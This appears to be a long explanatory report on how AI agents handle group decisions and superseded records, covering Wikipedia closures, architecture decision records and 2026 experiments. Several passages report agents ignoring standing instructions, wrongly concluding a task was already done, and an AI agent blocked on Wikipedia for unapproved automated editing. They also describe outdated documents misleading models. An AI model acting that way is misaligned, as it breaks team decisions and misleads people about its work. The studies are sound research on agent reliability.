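In one of Wikipedia's category discussions (2023), editors argued about the hyphen in "fully-protected". An unregistered participant cited Wikipedia's style manual, which advises against a hyphen after an adverb ending in "-ly", but accepted that "semi-protected" didn't break this rule. A closer weighing arguments could count that comment for more than several votes to keep the hyphen for consistency, even though its author wouldn't have been allowed to close the debate.

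A notice at the top of the archived debate marks the end of the discussion. Under the notice, people should not modify the debate and should post any further comments elsewhere, such as on the category's talk page or in a deletion review, where they can challenge the result.

If a closer decided to remove the hyphen, an administrator would add the old and new names to Wikipedia's *Categories for discussion/Working* page, in the section for that type of change. A bot called JJMC89 bot III checks the page at 17 and 47 minutes past each hour, so an entry normally waits up to 30 minutes, or longer if the bot is still working on a large job. The bot would then move the pages to the category with the new name. Under the instructions, administrators should check that a category is empty before deleting it and remove finished entries quickly.

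The page is fully protected, so only administrators can edit it. A closer who isn't an administrator has to ask one to add the entry. This takes a little time, but a second person sees the result before the bot acts on it.

The bot takes its instructions from the list, so it doesn't have to judge whether the editors agreed, whose argument was better or whether a late comment changed the result. A company could give its agent a similar list. Colleagues could keep arguing about the launch in the channel, but the agent would book only what Marta or her deputy had entered on a page that nobody else could edit.

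If an administrator misreads the closing statement or types the wrong name on the list, the bot may carry out the mistake on hundreds of pages. Someone who took over an administrator's account could also misuse the list without touching the debate. The half-hourly schedule gives people a short time to notice, though nobody designed it as a period for objections.

Most mistakes with categories are easy to undo. A bot can reverse a renaming by moving the pages back. Merging two categories is harder to reverse because the combined category doesn't show which one each page came from, so somebody would have to work that out from the edit history.

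### Challenging a closure

Editors who disagree with a closure usually start by questioning the closer on the closer's talk page. If that doesn't settle it, they can go to an administrators' noticeboard. Decisions to delete an article have a dedicated review page, but RfCs had none when Zhang wrote her thesis. An editor can also start a new RfC on the same question. Doing this soon after a closure annoys people, but Wikipedia eventually allows it because consensus can change.

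Zhang found a list, kept mainly by two editors, of 80 RfC closures that went to review between 2011 and mid-2017. Reviewers upheld 40% of them. In another 25%, someone withdrew, overturned or reverted the closure, or reopened the discussion. The 80 cases were 1.1% of the RfCs in her data, though the list may have been incomplete. People presumably challenge the closures that look weakest, so the 25% is not an error rate for closers in general.

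As in the Rust project, a complaint alone does not suspend the decision. During a formal review, though, it would be sensible for an agent to pause work that is hard to undo. A quarter of the reviewed closures changed, so a short pause could avoid a lot of repair work.

### A third of requests for comment went stale

The method depends on someone being willing to close the discussion. *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (2018), a study led by Jane Im, measured how often nobody did. Zhang, a co-author, reports the results in her thesis. The team collected 7,316 RfCs from 2011 to 2017 by searching for Legobot's edits, and published them as Im's *rfc.sql* (2018). They could determine how 7,087 of these had ended.

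| How the RfC ended | Number | Share | What an agent would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor closed it formally | 4,086 | 57.7% | A closing statement |
| Someone removed the tag without a formal closure | 672 | 9.5% | No closing statement, but perhaps an obvious consensus or a withdrawal |
| Nobody ended it, and Legobot removed the tag | 2,329 | 32.9% | No closing statement, and often no clear result |

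Legobot's removal of a tag shows only that time has passed. An agent that treated the missing tag as a decision would make the same mistake as one that acted on a Loomio poll with no stated outcome.

The 32.9% figure somewhat overstates how many disputes remained unresolved, because participants could have reached agreement and forgotten to remove the tag. The team read 40 randomly chosen RfCs that had no formal closure, and in four of them the consensus was obvious. In two of those four, a bot had removed the tag.

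Even RfCs that somebody closed formally took an average of 45.6 days from start to finish. Of those days, 16.7 came after the last comment, so editors spent 37% of the time waiting for the closing statement. Durations varied widely, and some discussions lasted for months.

The team interviewed ten of the most frequent closers to find out why closers stayed away. Six said some discussions were too complicated to understand, and six mentioned lacking expertise in the subject. Most said their hardest closures had taken several hours, sometimes spread over days. The average RfC had 34 comments from 12 people, but the largest had 2,375 comments from 831.

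The people who started RfCs caused some of the trouble. Of the 40 that the team read, 22 contained comments about the RfC itself, and 14 of these had a problem caused by the initiator, such as a vague or slanted question. Four had excessive bickering. The reason was not clear from the discussion in the other 18, though a lack of outside interest may explain some of them.

Closers also had personal reasons to avoid difficult disputes, which are the ones that most need a neutral closer. One said that in some RfCs, participants would come to the closer's talk page to question the closure, whatever the outcome. A closer who had ended a dispute between two large factions later saw people cite that closure as a reason to oppose their application for another role.

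The team trained a model that predicted whether an RfC would go stale with 75.3% accuracy, about eight percentage points better than always predicting that it would not. The gain is modest, but the model could help an agent decide which discussions to bring to closers' attention. In MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, the researchers also suggest tools that organise long discussions and let several people close a discussion together.

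### Backlogs and the power of a few closers

There seem to be no comparable figures for RfCs after 2017, but closers were still in short supply. In May 2024, Wikipedia's closure requests noticeboard, where people ask for a closer, had a backlog notice. In December 2025, a table on Wikipedia's categories for discussion page listed 126 category discussions from November and December, and only two about deleting articles. The table appears to count discussions waiting for a closer. If so, the bot's half-hour wait is much shorter than the delay before anyone gives it a job.

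Under the noticeboard's instructions, editors should save closers' time by moving on without requesting a closure when the consensus is clear. This is sensible for the editors, who can see that they agree, but it leaves an agent without a marker in the cases where a person could most easily write one. A participant could solve this by posting a one-line statement of the consensus, and leave disputes to a neutral closer.

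Another response is to let a few people make most of the decisions. Gao and Ji (2026), in *Who Decides What Stays and Why?*, studied all 47,030 debates about deleting articles on Chinese Wikipedia from 2020 to 2024. In 2023, one administrator, Shizhao, made 6,312 decisions, about 17 a day. That was 89.9% of that year's total, excluding cases that closers had only relisted. On English Wikipedia, the busiest closer in Im's data had closed 352 RfCs, about 9% of the formal closures.

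Gao and Ji also compared closers' decisions with the votes in 5,920 cases with at least two identifiable votes. The decision matched the majority in 57% to 67% of cases, depending on the year. Closers went against the majority in 4% to 13%, and the rest had no clear majority or ended without consensus. An agent that predicted results by counting votes would therefore have been wrong fairly often, even though closers seldom went against the majority.

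The two busiest closers, Shizhao and Manchiu, each went against the majority about 7% of the time. When they did, Shizhao more often deleted articles that editors had voted to keep, while Manchiu more often kept articles that editors had voted to delete. In 2020, the share of cases that ended in deletion ranged from 53% to 90% depending on who closed them. Some of these differences may reflect which cases the closers chose, so they don't prove that the closers would have judged the same debate differently. But they are a reason to want more than one closer and to require closers to explain their decisions. Gao and Ji found no stated reason for 25.7% of the deletions.

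Closers can relist a debate when too few people have taken part. Relisting grew from under 5% of cases to 47.9%, but 95.7% of the relisted entries contained no new discussion. An agent waiting for a decision in one of these debates would see activity on the page but no progress.

### Canvassing and duplicate accounts

People can distort the apparent support for each side of a debate by canvassing or sock-puppeting. Canvassing means recruiting participants in a biased way, for example by notifying only editors who are likely to agree. Sock-puppeting means using several accounts to look like several people. If software carried out the option with the most votes, either method could be enough to win.

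On Wikipedia, a cheater also has to convince the closer, who may give ten votes that merely repeat "support" less weight than one argument based on policy. Editors who suspect duplicate accounts can request an investigation, and Wikipedia handles offenders through its misconduct procedures. If the closer misses the cheating, people can point it out in a closure review.

These defences take effort, and suspicion can also delay a result. One frequent closer told the researchers that they probably wouldn't close an RfC if they suspected sock-puppeting. An unresolved dispute often leaves the existing text in place, so someone who is losing might benefit from making the debate look suspicious or unpleasant enough that nobody closes it.

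### Comments and closures written by AI

Weighing arguments is a weaker defence when arguments take little effort to write. A person with ten accounts once had to write ten different arguments to look convincing. A language model can write them in a minute, citing a policy in each, and the closer has to read them all.

Wikipedia's editors began to respond in January 2025, when an RfC closed with consensus to discount the "obvious use of generative LLMs" in discussions (The Signpost, 2025). The resulting rule, reproduced in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, lets editors strike out or collapse comments, nominations and opening statements that a model has obviously generated, "not merely refined". In formal discussions, it can also lead to the quick closure of irrelevant or disruptive debates. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* lists the rule as part of a guideline.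 Wikipedia's large language models page strongly discourages people from using a model to write their comments without saying so.

Under these rules, editors catch careless users more easily than determined ones, because they can remove only what is obvious. The rules also give people something new to argue about. By October 2025, a significant share of the conduct disputes on one administrators' noticeboard involved misuse of a language model or accusations of it, according to The Signpost's *Discussion report* (2025).

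The guideline's list doesn't mention closing statements, but an agent that started closing debates would probably run into the rules on automation. In February 2026, an AI agent called Tom opened an account as TomWikiAssist and began editing articles. When volunteers asked, it said it was an AI agent. Wikipedia blocked it indefinitely for using AI-generated content and automating actions without approval (Ta Nea, *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent*, 2026). In March, Wikipedia also banned using AI models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions that include copy-editing and translation (Semafor, *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles*, 2026).

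An agent could still help closers privately, for instance by summarizing a long debate, grouping the comments and linking each point to the person who made it. The closer would have to check the summary against the thread, because missing one well-founded objection could change the result. Reading the whole debate takes closers several hours, so the agent would save time only if checking its summary were much quicker.

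## Architecture decision records read by coding agents

Wikipedia's bot works from a list of jobs, and the reasons for each job are in a separate archived debate. An architecture decision record (ADR) instead keeps a software team's decision and its reasons together. A coding agent, an AI system that reads and changes a project's files over many steps, can open an ADR like any other file.

### The 2011 format and later templates

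The software developer Michael Nygard proposed architecture decision records in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He worried about newcomers who find a puzzling decision in a project and can't learn the reason for it, so they have to either accept it or change it blindly. A team that accepts too many decisions this way becomes afraid to change anything, while a newcomer who changes one may break something they didn't know mattered. A coding agent that joins a project for an hour is in the same position as these newcomers.

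Nygard's record has a title, context, decision, status and consequences, and fits on one or two pages. The team numbers its records in order, never reuses a number and keeps superseded records. When Nygard published his post about the format, his colleagues had used it for only about three months. Six to ten developers had rotated through the projects that used it, and all of them said they valued the context the records gave.

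Later templates add more fields. *Markdown Any Decision Records* (MADR), a free template, has a section for the options the team considered and fields for the date, the deciders and the people they consulted. It also adds "rejected" to the possible statuses. But all the fields at the top are optional, including the status, so a team can follow the template and still not mark a decision as final for an agent. According to ozimmer.ch (2022), the date is when someone last updated the decision, which may be long after the team accepted it.

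Martin Fowler's *Architecture Decision Record* (2026) describes current practice, in which a team should never reopen or change an accepted record, only supersede it with a new one. Fowler also suggests recording how confident the team is in the decision and what changes should lead the team to reconsider it.

### A record and its replacement

Suppose Marta's company sells event tickets through a website that Dev and Ruth maintain. In March, they write this record:

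```
4. Send customer emails directly from the web server

Status: accepted
Date: 2026-03-02
Deciders: Dev, Ruth

Context
We send about 200 emails a day. A queue would be one more
service to look after.

Decision
We will send each email before the customer's next page loads.

Consequences
The code stays simple. If the email provider is slow, our
pages will be slow too. Review this if we pass 2,000 a day.
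```

On 14 May the company launches its product, and the website slows to a halt. Four days later, the team replaces the decision:

```
9. Send customer emails through a queue

Status: accepted (supersedes ADR 4)
Date: 2026-05-18
Deciders: Dev, Ruth, Marta

Context
On 14 May we sent 6,000 emails. The provider slowed down, and
customers could not pay for eleven minutes.

Decision
We will put every email in a queue, and a separate program
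will send it. New code must use the queue even where older
code still sends email directly.

Consequences
Customers may wait a minute for an email. We have to monitor
the queue. We still have to convert the older code.
```

Dev also changes the status of ADR 4 to "superseded by ADR 9" and leaves the rest of it alone. An agent that later works on the website could treat each status like this:

| Status | What the agent should do |
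|---|---|
| Proposed | Don't build on it. Mention it if the task depends on the answer, and offer to compare the options. |
| Accepted | Follow it in new code. If the task conflicts with it, point this out and ask before departing from it. |
| Rejected | Don't implement it. Read the reasons before suggesting the same idea again. |
| Deprecated | Don't use it in new code. Leave existing code alone unless the task is to replace it, and ask what to use if the record names no replacement. |
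| Superseded | Follow the link to the newer record, and check that record's status too. Use the old one only as history. |
| Missing or unfamiliar | Ask, and don't assume that the team accepted it. |

"Accepted" means that the team agreed, which may be well before anyone changes the code. The agent should also read the status from the project's main version, because anyone drafting a record can type "accepted" in their own copy. Sometimes a program sets the status. Embedded Artistry's *Documenting Architectural Decisions Within Our Repositories* (2018) shows that the setup command of adr-tools, a program for managing ADRs, creates a first record already marked "Accepted". This does little harm because that record only commits the team to keeping ADRs, but a template that marked every new record "Accepted" would make the status worthless.

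The table assumes that the agent checks the status, which other experiments have tested, and that the status is readable. In *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026) collected 1,060 ADRs from 36 repositories. Their software could not read a status in 283 of them (27%).

An agent can misinterpret even a readable status. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) found 20 different status labels in 980 ADR files. They sorted the labels into two groups, placing "Proposed", "Submitted" and "WIP" (work in progress) with "Accepted". This may have been convenient for research, but an agent that used the same grouping would act on every open proposal too early.

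### A benchmark of recorded decisions

Dillon and Varanasi (2026), in *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, tested whether agents follow a team's decisions more often when they have access to a record of those decisions. Both work for Brief, which sells the tool they tested. They built an analytics website for the experiment, wrote 15 decisions for it, and set eight programming tasks that each involved two or three of the decisions. Each decision in a task was worth one to three points, depending on its importance, for a total of 41 points.

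Anthropic's Claude Code did every task three times in each of two conditions. In one, it had only the website's code. In the other, it also had Brief, which retrieved relevant decisions along with notes on customers and competitors. Brief then wrote a specification with a list of requirements and advised the agent while it worked.

| Average over three runs | Code only | With Brief |
|---|---|---|
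| Points for following decisions | 19 of 41 (46%) | 39 of 41 (95%) |
| Total cost of the eight tasks | $4.13 | $5.28 (28% more) |
| Time per task | About 5 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Results ready to merge | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In one task, the agent had to add a button for exporting data. The team had decided that every export must go through a function that logs it for security audits. The code included that function, but nothing in it indicated that exports had to use it, and the agent with only the code built a working export that skipped it. In another task, the agent with only the code had to split a long list of users into pages. It found some existing code for this, wrongly concluded that the job was already done, and changed nothing.

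The 49-point difference is probably larger than a company would gain from ADRs alone. Dillon and Varanasi didn't separate the effect of retrieving decisions from that of the planning and advice. The agent with Brief could also take up to 30 minutes per task. The other agent had a five-minute limit and used about five minutes on average, so it may sometimes have run out of time.

Dillon and Varanasi acknowledge that they designed the tasks to produce a gap. They also did not test an agent that read all the ADRs before starting. A company could set that up with one sentence of instructions, so it would most want to see this comparison before paying for a tool.

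They write that the agent with only the code followed 100% of the decisions visible there, but their table shows that it consistently followed only five of the eight. It followed another in half of its tasks and the other two not at all, including the choice of a standard tool for database queries. So making a decision visible to an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

The benchmark measures access to decisions. The agent was supposed to follow every decision in the set, so the results don't show how it would treat a proposal or a superseded record, or whether the word "accepted" makes any difference.

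### How often agents follow standing instructions

Marta's company could tell its agent to consult the ADRs by adding an instruction to a context file, such as AGENTS.md, which the agent reads when it starts work. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how often agents follow such instructions in real projects. They collected 621 versions of context files from projects that used GitHub's Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and matched them with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that the agents had made in 268 repositories.

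One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a short program to check each one. Many were dropped because they were vague, left no trace in the files or never applied to any of the commits, and 2,053 remained.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied, but few instructions were close to that average. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. This split is partly because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, so their score could only be 0% or 100%. But even among instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents followed 86% either always or never.

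If a team spot-checks a few rules and finds that the agent follows them, it has learned little about whether the agent follows the rest. Instructions about architecture, the category closest to ADRs, averaged only 38.2%, but there were just 40 of them and the difference from other categories was not statistically significant.

The checking programs were also unreliable. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them and found that only 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction asked for. The most common fault was being too strict, such as requiring a filename that the instruction gave only as an example. Other programs were too lenient, since many reported success whenever they found no evidence of a violation. It's hard to tell which fault had the greater effect. Some agents would also have done the right thing without the instruction, and Voria and colleagues had no way to count these cases.

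They couldn't have checked an instruction such as "read the accepted ADRs before you start", because a commit doesn't show which files the agent read. Dev could make it checkable by telling the agent to list, in its description of each change, the records it applied. He would then notice if a change to the email code didn't mention ADR 9.

### Old code against a written rule

After the team accepts ADR 9, most of the website still sends email the old way. An agent asked to add a refund email would find several working examples of the old method and one document describing the new one.

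*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of conflict in 5,625 trials with two Claude models and two OpenAI models. In each trial, an agent added a feature that it could write correctly in two ways, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. When the project had no relevant examples, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 trials. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. The prompt told them to follow the project's conventions, so the second result partly shows that they obeyed the prompt.

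Nearby code influenced the agents much more than code elsewhere in the project. When three files for the type of data the agent was working on used one method and three files for a related type used another, the agents adopted a method found only in the first three files in 347 of 360 trials, and a method found only in the other three in 13 of 360. If Ruth converted the newsletter to use the queue, an agent working on refunds might still copy the old refund code.

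Zhu and colleagues then made all the existing code conflict with the method they wanted and compared ways of telling the agent about that method. A trial succeeded if the new code worked and used the method.

| Guidance | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule that takes precedence over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

In a separate experiment, the written rule succeeded in all 60 trials when it was in the task description and in all 60 when it was in the context file. In four open-source projects, a rule in the context file raised successes from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

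These rates are far above the 59.8% that Voria and colleagues found. Zhu and colleagues gave the agents one precise rule that applied directly to the task, while the real context files had an average of 24 candidate instructions each, nearly a third of them not explicit. The checks in the controlled trials were probably more accurate too.

The trials support ending the decision in ADR 9 with an instruction to use the queue even where older code doesn't. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test a rule without a statement of precedence, so it isn't clear how much that instruction adds. Their agents also received the rule automatically, whereas an ADR in a folder has no effect unless the agent opens it.

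Dev could get around this by copying the decision from each accepted record into the context file, but he would then have two copies to keep up to date. If he marked ADR 4 as superseded but forgot to delete its line from the context file, the agent would start every task with the wrong rule.

### Using a model to find violations

An agent could also compare finished code with the team's records. Su and colleagues tried this with 980 ADR files from 109 GitHub repositories. The files contained 1,471 decisions, and the researchers kept the 1,317 whose status they counted as accepted.

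For each decision, software retrieved the five pieces of code that seemed most relevant. A small model called Marco-o1 judged whether the code complied with the decision, violated it or was insufficient to tell. Three other small models then gave their own verdicts.

The researchers checked 305 of the decisions by hand. The four models' accuracy ranged from 83% to 91%, and Marco-o1 did best. It found 88% of the violations, and 93% of those it reported were real. It did worst when the code couldn't show whether a decision had been followed, for example because the decision concerned costs or the way a team worked. It recognised only 69% of those cases. Decisions about deployment and cloud services accounted for 39 of the 92 cases that models got wrong.

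The accuracy figures probably make the method look better than it is. The models had to report a violation if the five pieces of code showed no sign of the decision. Every project had more than 28,000 lines of code, so the evidence could easily have been elsewhere. The researchers judged the same material as the models, so they could have missed that evidence too. Because they counted proposals as accepted, some apparent violations may have been departures from ideas the team never adopted.

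Larger models might do better, though the study didn't include any. Even an accurate model couldn't tell from the code alone whether a violation was a mistake, because the team may have changed its mind and forgotten to write a new record. The agent should therefore report the conflict to someone like Dev and leave the code alone until he answers.

Some decisions allow a simpler check. MADR has an optional "Confirmation" section for explaining how the team will confirm that it has implemented a decision. MADR's *Use “Confirmation” as Heading* explains that the template avoids the word "verification" to allow informal checks too. For ADR 9, Dev could write an automated test that fails if new code contacts the email provider directly. The test would catch violations by people as well as agents, and wouldn't depend on a model's reading of the record.

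### The effort of writing records

An ADR takes longer to write than a one-line log entry, but it can help with many later tasks. If it takes c minutes to write and affects n later tasks, and e0, e1 and L are the error rates and the loss from the earlier test for markers, it pays when

c < n(e0 − e1)L

In an invented example, ADR 9 took 30 minutes to write, and finding and fixing an email that bypasses the queue takes 40 minutes. If the record reduces the share of tasks with this mistake from 50% to 10%, it saves an average of 0.4 × 40 = 16 minutes per task, so after two tasks it has saved more time than it took to write. A record about code that nobody will touch again saves no time. The cost of running the agent matters much less, since the 28% increase in Dillon and Varanasi's benchmark was only about 14 cents per task.

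Even so, few open-source teams keep many records. *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues, 2023) found that adoption on GitHub was low but rising every year. About half of the repositories with ADRs had only one to five, which may mean many teams tried the format and gave up. *Architecture Decision Records Adoption Impact and Developer Engagement* (Garcia De Santana and colleagues, 2026) still described adoption as inconsistent. Companies with private code might keep better records, but these studies don't cover them.

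An agent shouldn't conclude from a missing record that a team never made a decision. In a project with three ADRs, most decisions will be in the code, in old conversations or in people's memories.

An agent that fills the gaps by writing ADRs from the code may record the wrong reasons, because code shows what the team chose but seldom why. An agent could see that the website uses a queue without knowing that the team added it because customers had been unable to pay on launch day. If the agent guessed that the team wanted to save money on email, a later reader might remove the queue when a cheaper provider came along.

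There is little evidence on how often agents invent reasons like this. In the study by Su and colleagues, eight of the 92 errors came from assumptions that the code didn't support, even though the prompt repeatedly warned against them. But those models were judging whether code complied with a decision, and they weren't asked to explain the decision. When drafting records from meetings, the tool that da Silva and Gama tested made the related mistake of including decisions that nobody had made.

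A cautious agent would link every reason in a draft to the message or document it came from, and write "reason unknown" if it found none. It would also leave the status as "proposed" until one of the deciders changed it.

### Records that outlast their reasons

An agent that follows written rules faithfully may also follow outdated ones. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, but their agents followed a single rule over every existing example, and would presumably have done so even if the rule had been a year out of date. That would be the blind acceptance Nygard warned about, and old records can do more harm as agents get better at obeying them.

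On the morning of 14 May, ADR 4 was still marked "accepted", although the website was about to send 6,000 emails. The team had written in advance that it would review the decision above 2,000 emails a day. An agent working on the email code could have compared the expected traffic with that limit and warned Dev. It would have been legitimate to reopen the decision on those grounds because the team had already agreed to them. The agent should still have followed ADR 4 until the team replaced it.

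Most records probably have no such condition. An agent can ask whether the context for these records still holds, but only if it has a specific reason, such as a change in traffic or a discontinued product. Asking about every record older than a year will waste more of the team's time than the old records do.

Superseding one record can also make others wrong. Suppose the team decided in ADR 6 that the confirmation page would tell customers "We have emailed your ticket". This was true when the website sent each email before loading the next page. After ADR 9, the email may still be in the queue. ADR 6 doesn't refer to ADR 4, so Dev could easily miss the connection, and an agent would find a record marked "accepted" and keep the message.

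Sandulu and colleagues call an earlier decision a premise of a later one if reversing it would force the team to review the later one. Their example comes from Content Publisher, a British government publishing system. Its ninth record describes how to store documents in the system's own database. This makes sense only because the team had decided in the second record to have a local database, but the ninth record doesn't mention the second.

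Two Claude models looked for premises of 60 ADRs among earlier records in the same projects. For 58 of the premises, the models agreed on whether the later record referred to the earlier one, and in 16 of these cases (28%) it did not. A person who labeled 32 of these cases without seeing the models' answers agreed with them on 30.

But replacing a record seems to have left few others out of date. Among 66 superseded ADRs in 29 repositories, Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three cases in which a later record still depended on the old decision. The true number may be higher, because they searched for unwritten connections in only 30 of the 66 cases and left out records written after the replacement. Still, for a company with a handful of ADRs, unrecorded decisions are probably a bigger risk than records left out of date this way.

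A model could suggest which records to review. Given an ADR and a list of earlier ones, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, found 85% of the premises. About a third of its suggestions were wrong, usually because two records covered the same topic without one depending on the other. When Dev supersedes ADR 4, an agent could run this check on each later record and give him a short list. He would have to read a few irrelevant records but would have a good chance of noticing ADR 6 before a customer complained about a missing ticket.

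## Experiments on whether models heed a label saying which record is current

When Dev marks ADR 4 "superseded by ADR 9", he assumes that an agent will look at the status and act on it. But the agent may work from a summary that leaves the status out, or it may read the status and follow the old record anyway. Six studies published between July and November 2026 tested parts of this assumption. They used business rules, official guidance, technical standards, values from revision histories, competing instructions and one assistant's choices for a user. None used a real group's decisions, so applying their results to a decision log takes some guesswork.

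### Six memories and two checks

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, put language models in charge of growth at a fictional software company. Each agent inherited six one-line memories from earlier agents and analysts. According to one, promotional pricing had raised new accounts by 31%, but renewals had then fallen by 12 points, so the company shouldn't use it again. A longer analysis on day 68 had found that the drop in renewals was an error and had approved discounts as a response to price competition, but the memory still contained the old rule against promotional pricing.

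Each episode went like this:

1. On day 76, the agent reads the six memories, names up to two whose source records it wants to check, and states what it plans to do.
2. The archive returns those records. Each has a status line that says whether it is current or superseded, and a superseded record comes with its replacement.
3. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices again, and the agent chooses one of five actions. Promotional pricing is the tempting one.

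The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the discount memory included the warning, the agents checked it in 20.1% of episodes, and in 23.1% when Nakayashiki repeated the experiment with new wording. When neutral text replaced the warning, they checked it in 66.9% and 72.9% of episodes. Checking two memories at random would have included it a third of the time. A stated limit seems to make a memory look settled, so agents check something else. In one episode, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to improve the product's messages to new users and used both checks on memories that supported this plan.

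After the limit was withdrawn, agents still followed it in 116 of 150 episodes (77%), and in 112 of 150 (75%) when the experiment was repeated. Nakayashiki then kept the number of checks at two but used one of them to fetch the discount record, whatever the agent had asked for. The table shows how often agents' final choices agreed with the current record.

| Experiment | Agent chose both checks | One check redirected |
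|---|---|---|
| Main run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Repeat with new wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Choosing a supplier | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The supplier figures come from a corrected version. In the original, a contract expired in three days but switching suppliers took six weeks, so agents had a good reason to ignore the updated record. Redirecting a check still raised the number of choices that agreed with it from 38 to 130.

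The status line worked when agents saw it. In the main run, all 32 agents that chose to check the discount memory then followed the new record, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't check it.

What models checked varied a lot, both between models and for the same model in different settings. In the main run, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 never checked the discount memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 checked it in 76% of episodes. In the corrected supplier scenario, however, Haiku 4.5 checked the outdated memory every time. A company that tests its agent on one kind of record therefore can't assume the agent will check other kinds equally well.

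Skipping the check may have been reasonable. The prompt described the memories as generally reliable, and when the limit still held, agents made the right choice in 149 of 150 episodes. If one such limit in 20 were out of date, agents would make the wrong decision about 4.5% of the time at the main run's error rates, and redirecting one check to the limit would cut this to about 0.2%. This estimate assumes that checking one fewer of the other memories does no harm. That was true in the experiment, where the other five were all accurate, but in a real store an agent might miss another outdated record.

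### Getting agents to check the right memory

Giving agents more checks helped them reach the discount memory. In a separate test, they did so in 5% of episodes with one check, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four.

Showing agents the date of the latest source record did not make them more likely to check a withdrawn limit. Nakayashiki added this date to every memory, and three of the six memories were older than their latest source record. The share of agents that checked the withdrawn limit went from 19.3% to 15.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. More of them checked another memory, whose newer record only confirmed it. Agents could tell from the date that something had changed, but not whether the change mattered. The prompt may also have weakened the cue, because it included a statement that the archive would return the original record.

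Agents did much better with one added sentence, which told them to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the available actions. In a set where three memories stated limits and only the one on discounts was out of date, the sentence raised correct choices from 16 out of 150 to all 150. A similar sentence telling agents to prefer the oldest memories made no difference.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that checked two of the three limits at random would reach the outdated one two-thirds of the time. When agents had only one check, the rule raised the share that reached the outdated limit from 0.3% to 43.7%, compared with 33% expected by chance. Individual models ranged from 12% to 96%. The outdated limit was also always the one that ruled out the tempting action. If it had concerned some other action, the agents might have used their checks on limits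 that were still in force.

Checks on a small decision log shouldn't need this kind of rationing. A script can read the status of every ADR in a second. It could also remove leftover lines in the context file that Dev might forget and an agent would have little reason to check. Rationing matters when a check takes a person's time, such as asking Marta whether a spending limit still applies. The company could tell the agent to ask first about limits that would block what it's about to do.

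Nakayashiki wrote both the outdated limits and their replacements for two scripted businesses, each with six memories. The experiment shows how agents behave after a limit goes out of date, but not how often limits go out of date. The discount memory is the closest thing in the six studies to a group's decision, because it states a policy that the company later reversed. But agents saw only a revised analysis, with no discussion, no vote and no person closing the discussion.

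### Publication dates and expiry dates

Sometimes the agent's context includes the old document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) contains 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. The cases concern facts and official guidance. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a four-decade-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies.

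Researchers took medical questions that a model answered correctly unaided, then added one outdated document to the prompt. A Llama model got 30% of them wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their existing knowledge, the error rates rose to 66% and 75%. A company could cause the same problem by telling its agent to "follow everything in the decisions folder". Telling it to "follow the accepted records" at least directs it to each record's status.

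To find out what would make a model stop using an old document, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 cases in which the guidance stopped applying on a clear date. They changed only the date of the question, from before the guidance stopped applying to after. Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt included the date the document stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50. Llama switched in 47 when a sentence gave that date and in 50 when a small table gave it.

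Publication dates alone don't show whether a document has been replaced, so a model that hadn't learned of the change may have had no way to tell, and the expiry date provided that information. Smaller models used it less well. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the old answer only 18 to 42 percentage points less often after the change than before it. All four models date from 2024, and current ones may do better, but GPT-5.5 still abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after receiving an outdated document.

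Falsely labeling the old document "most current" caused fewer mistakes than telling the models to follow it. The label led Qwen to make more mistakes but had no clear effect on Llama. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, adding the label had no clear effect on either model.

Ahmed and colleagues also asked models to classify each document as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama classified all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen usually classified the outdated ones as uncertain. Both models sometimes followed a document after classifying it as superseded or uncertain. By contrast, Nakayashiki's agents nearly always dropped a superseded record, but they were newer models and received the replacement text along with the status. When an agent opens a superseded record, its software should therefore fetch the replacement automatically.

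### When the register misses a replacement

Besides missing or ignoring a change, a model may trust a wrong status over better evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this with four models that check other models' answers. The answers cited internet standards published by the Internet Engineering Task Force. These are also called RFCs, but they are finished documents, unlike the Rust project's proposals.

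One experiment used 48 standards that had each been replaced by a later one, and paired each old standard with an answer that wrongly cited it as current. The model judging the answer received the title, date and abstract of both documents, with no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. In some trials it also received a line from a register giving the old standard's status. When this line was correct, three judges caught all 48 errors and Gemma 4 26B caught 47.

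Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the register, so it listed 24 old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught with different versions of the line.

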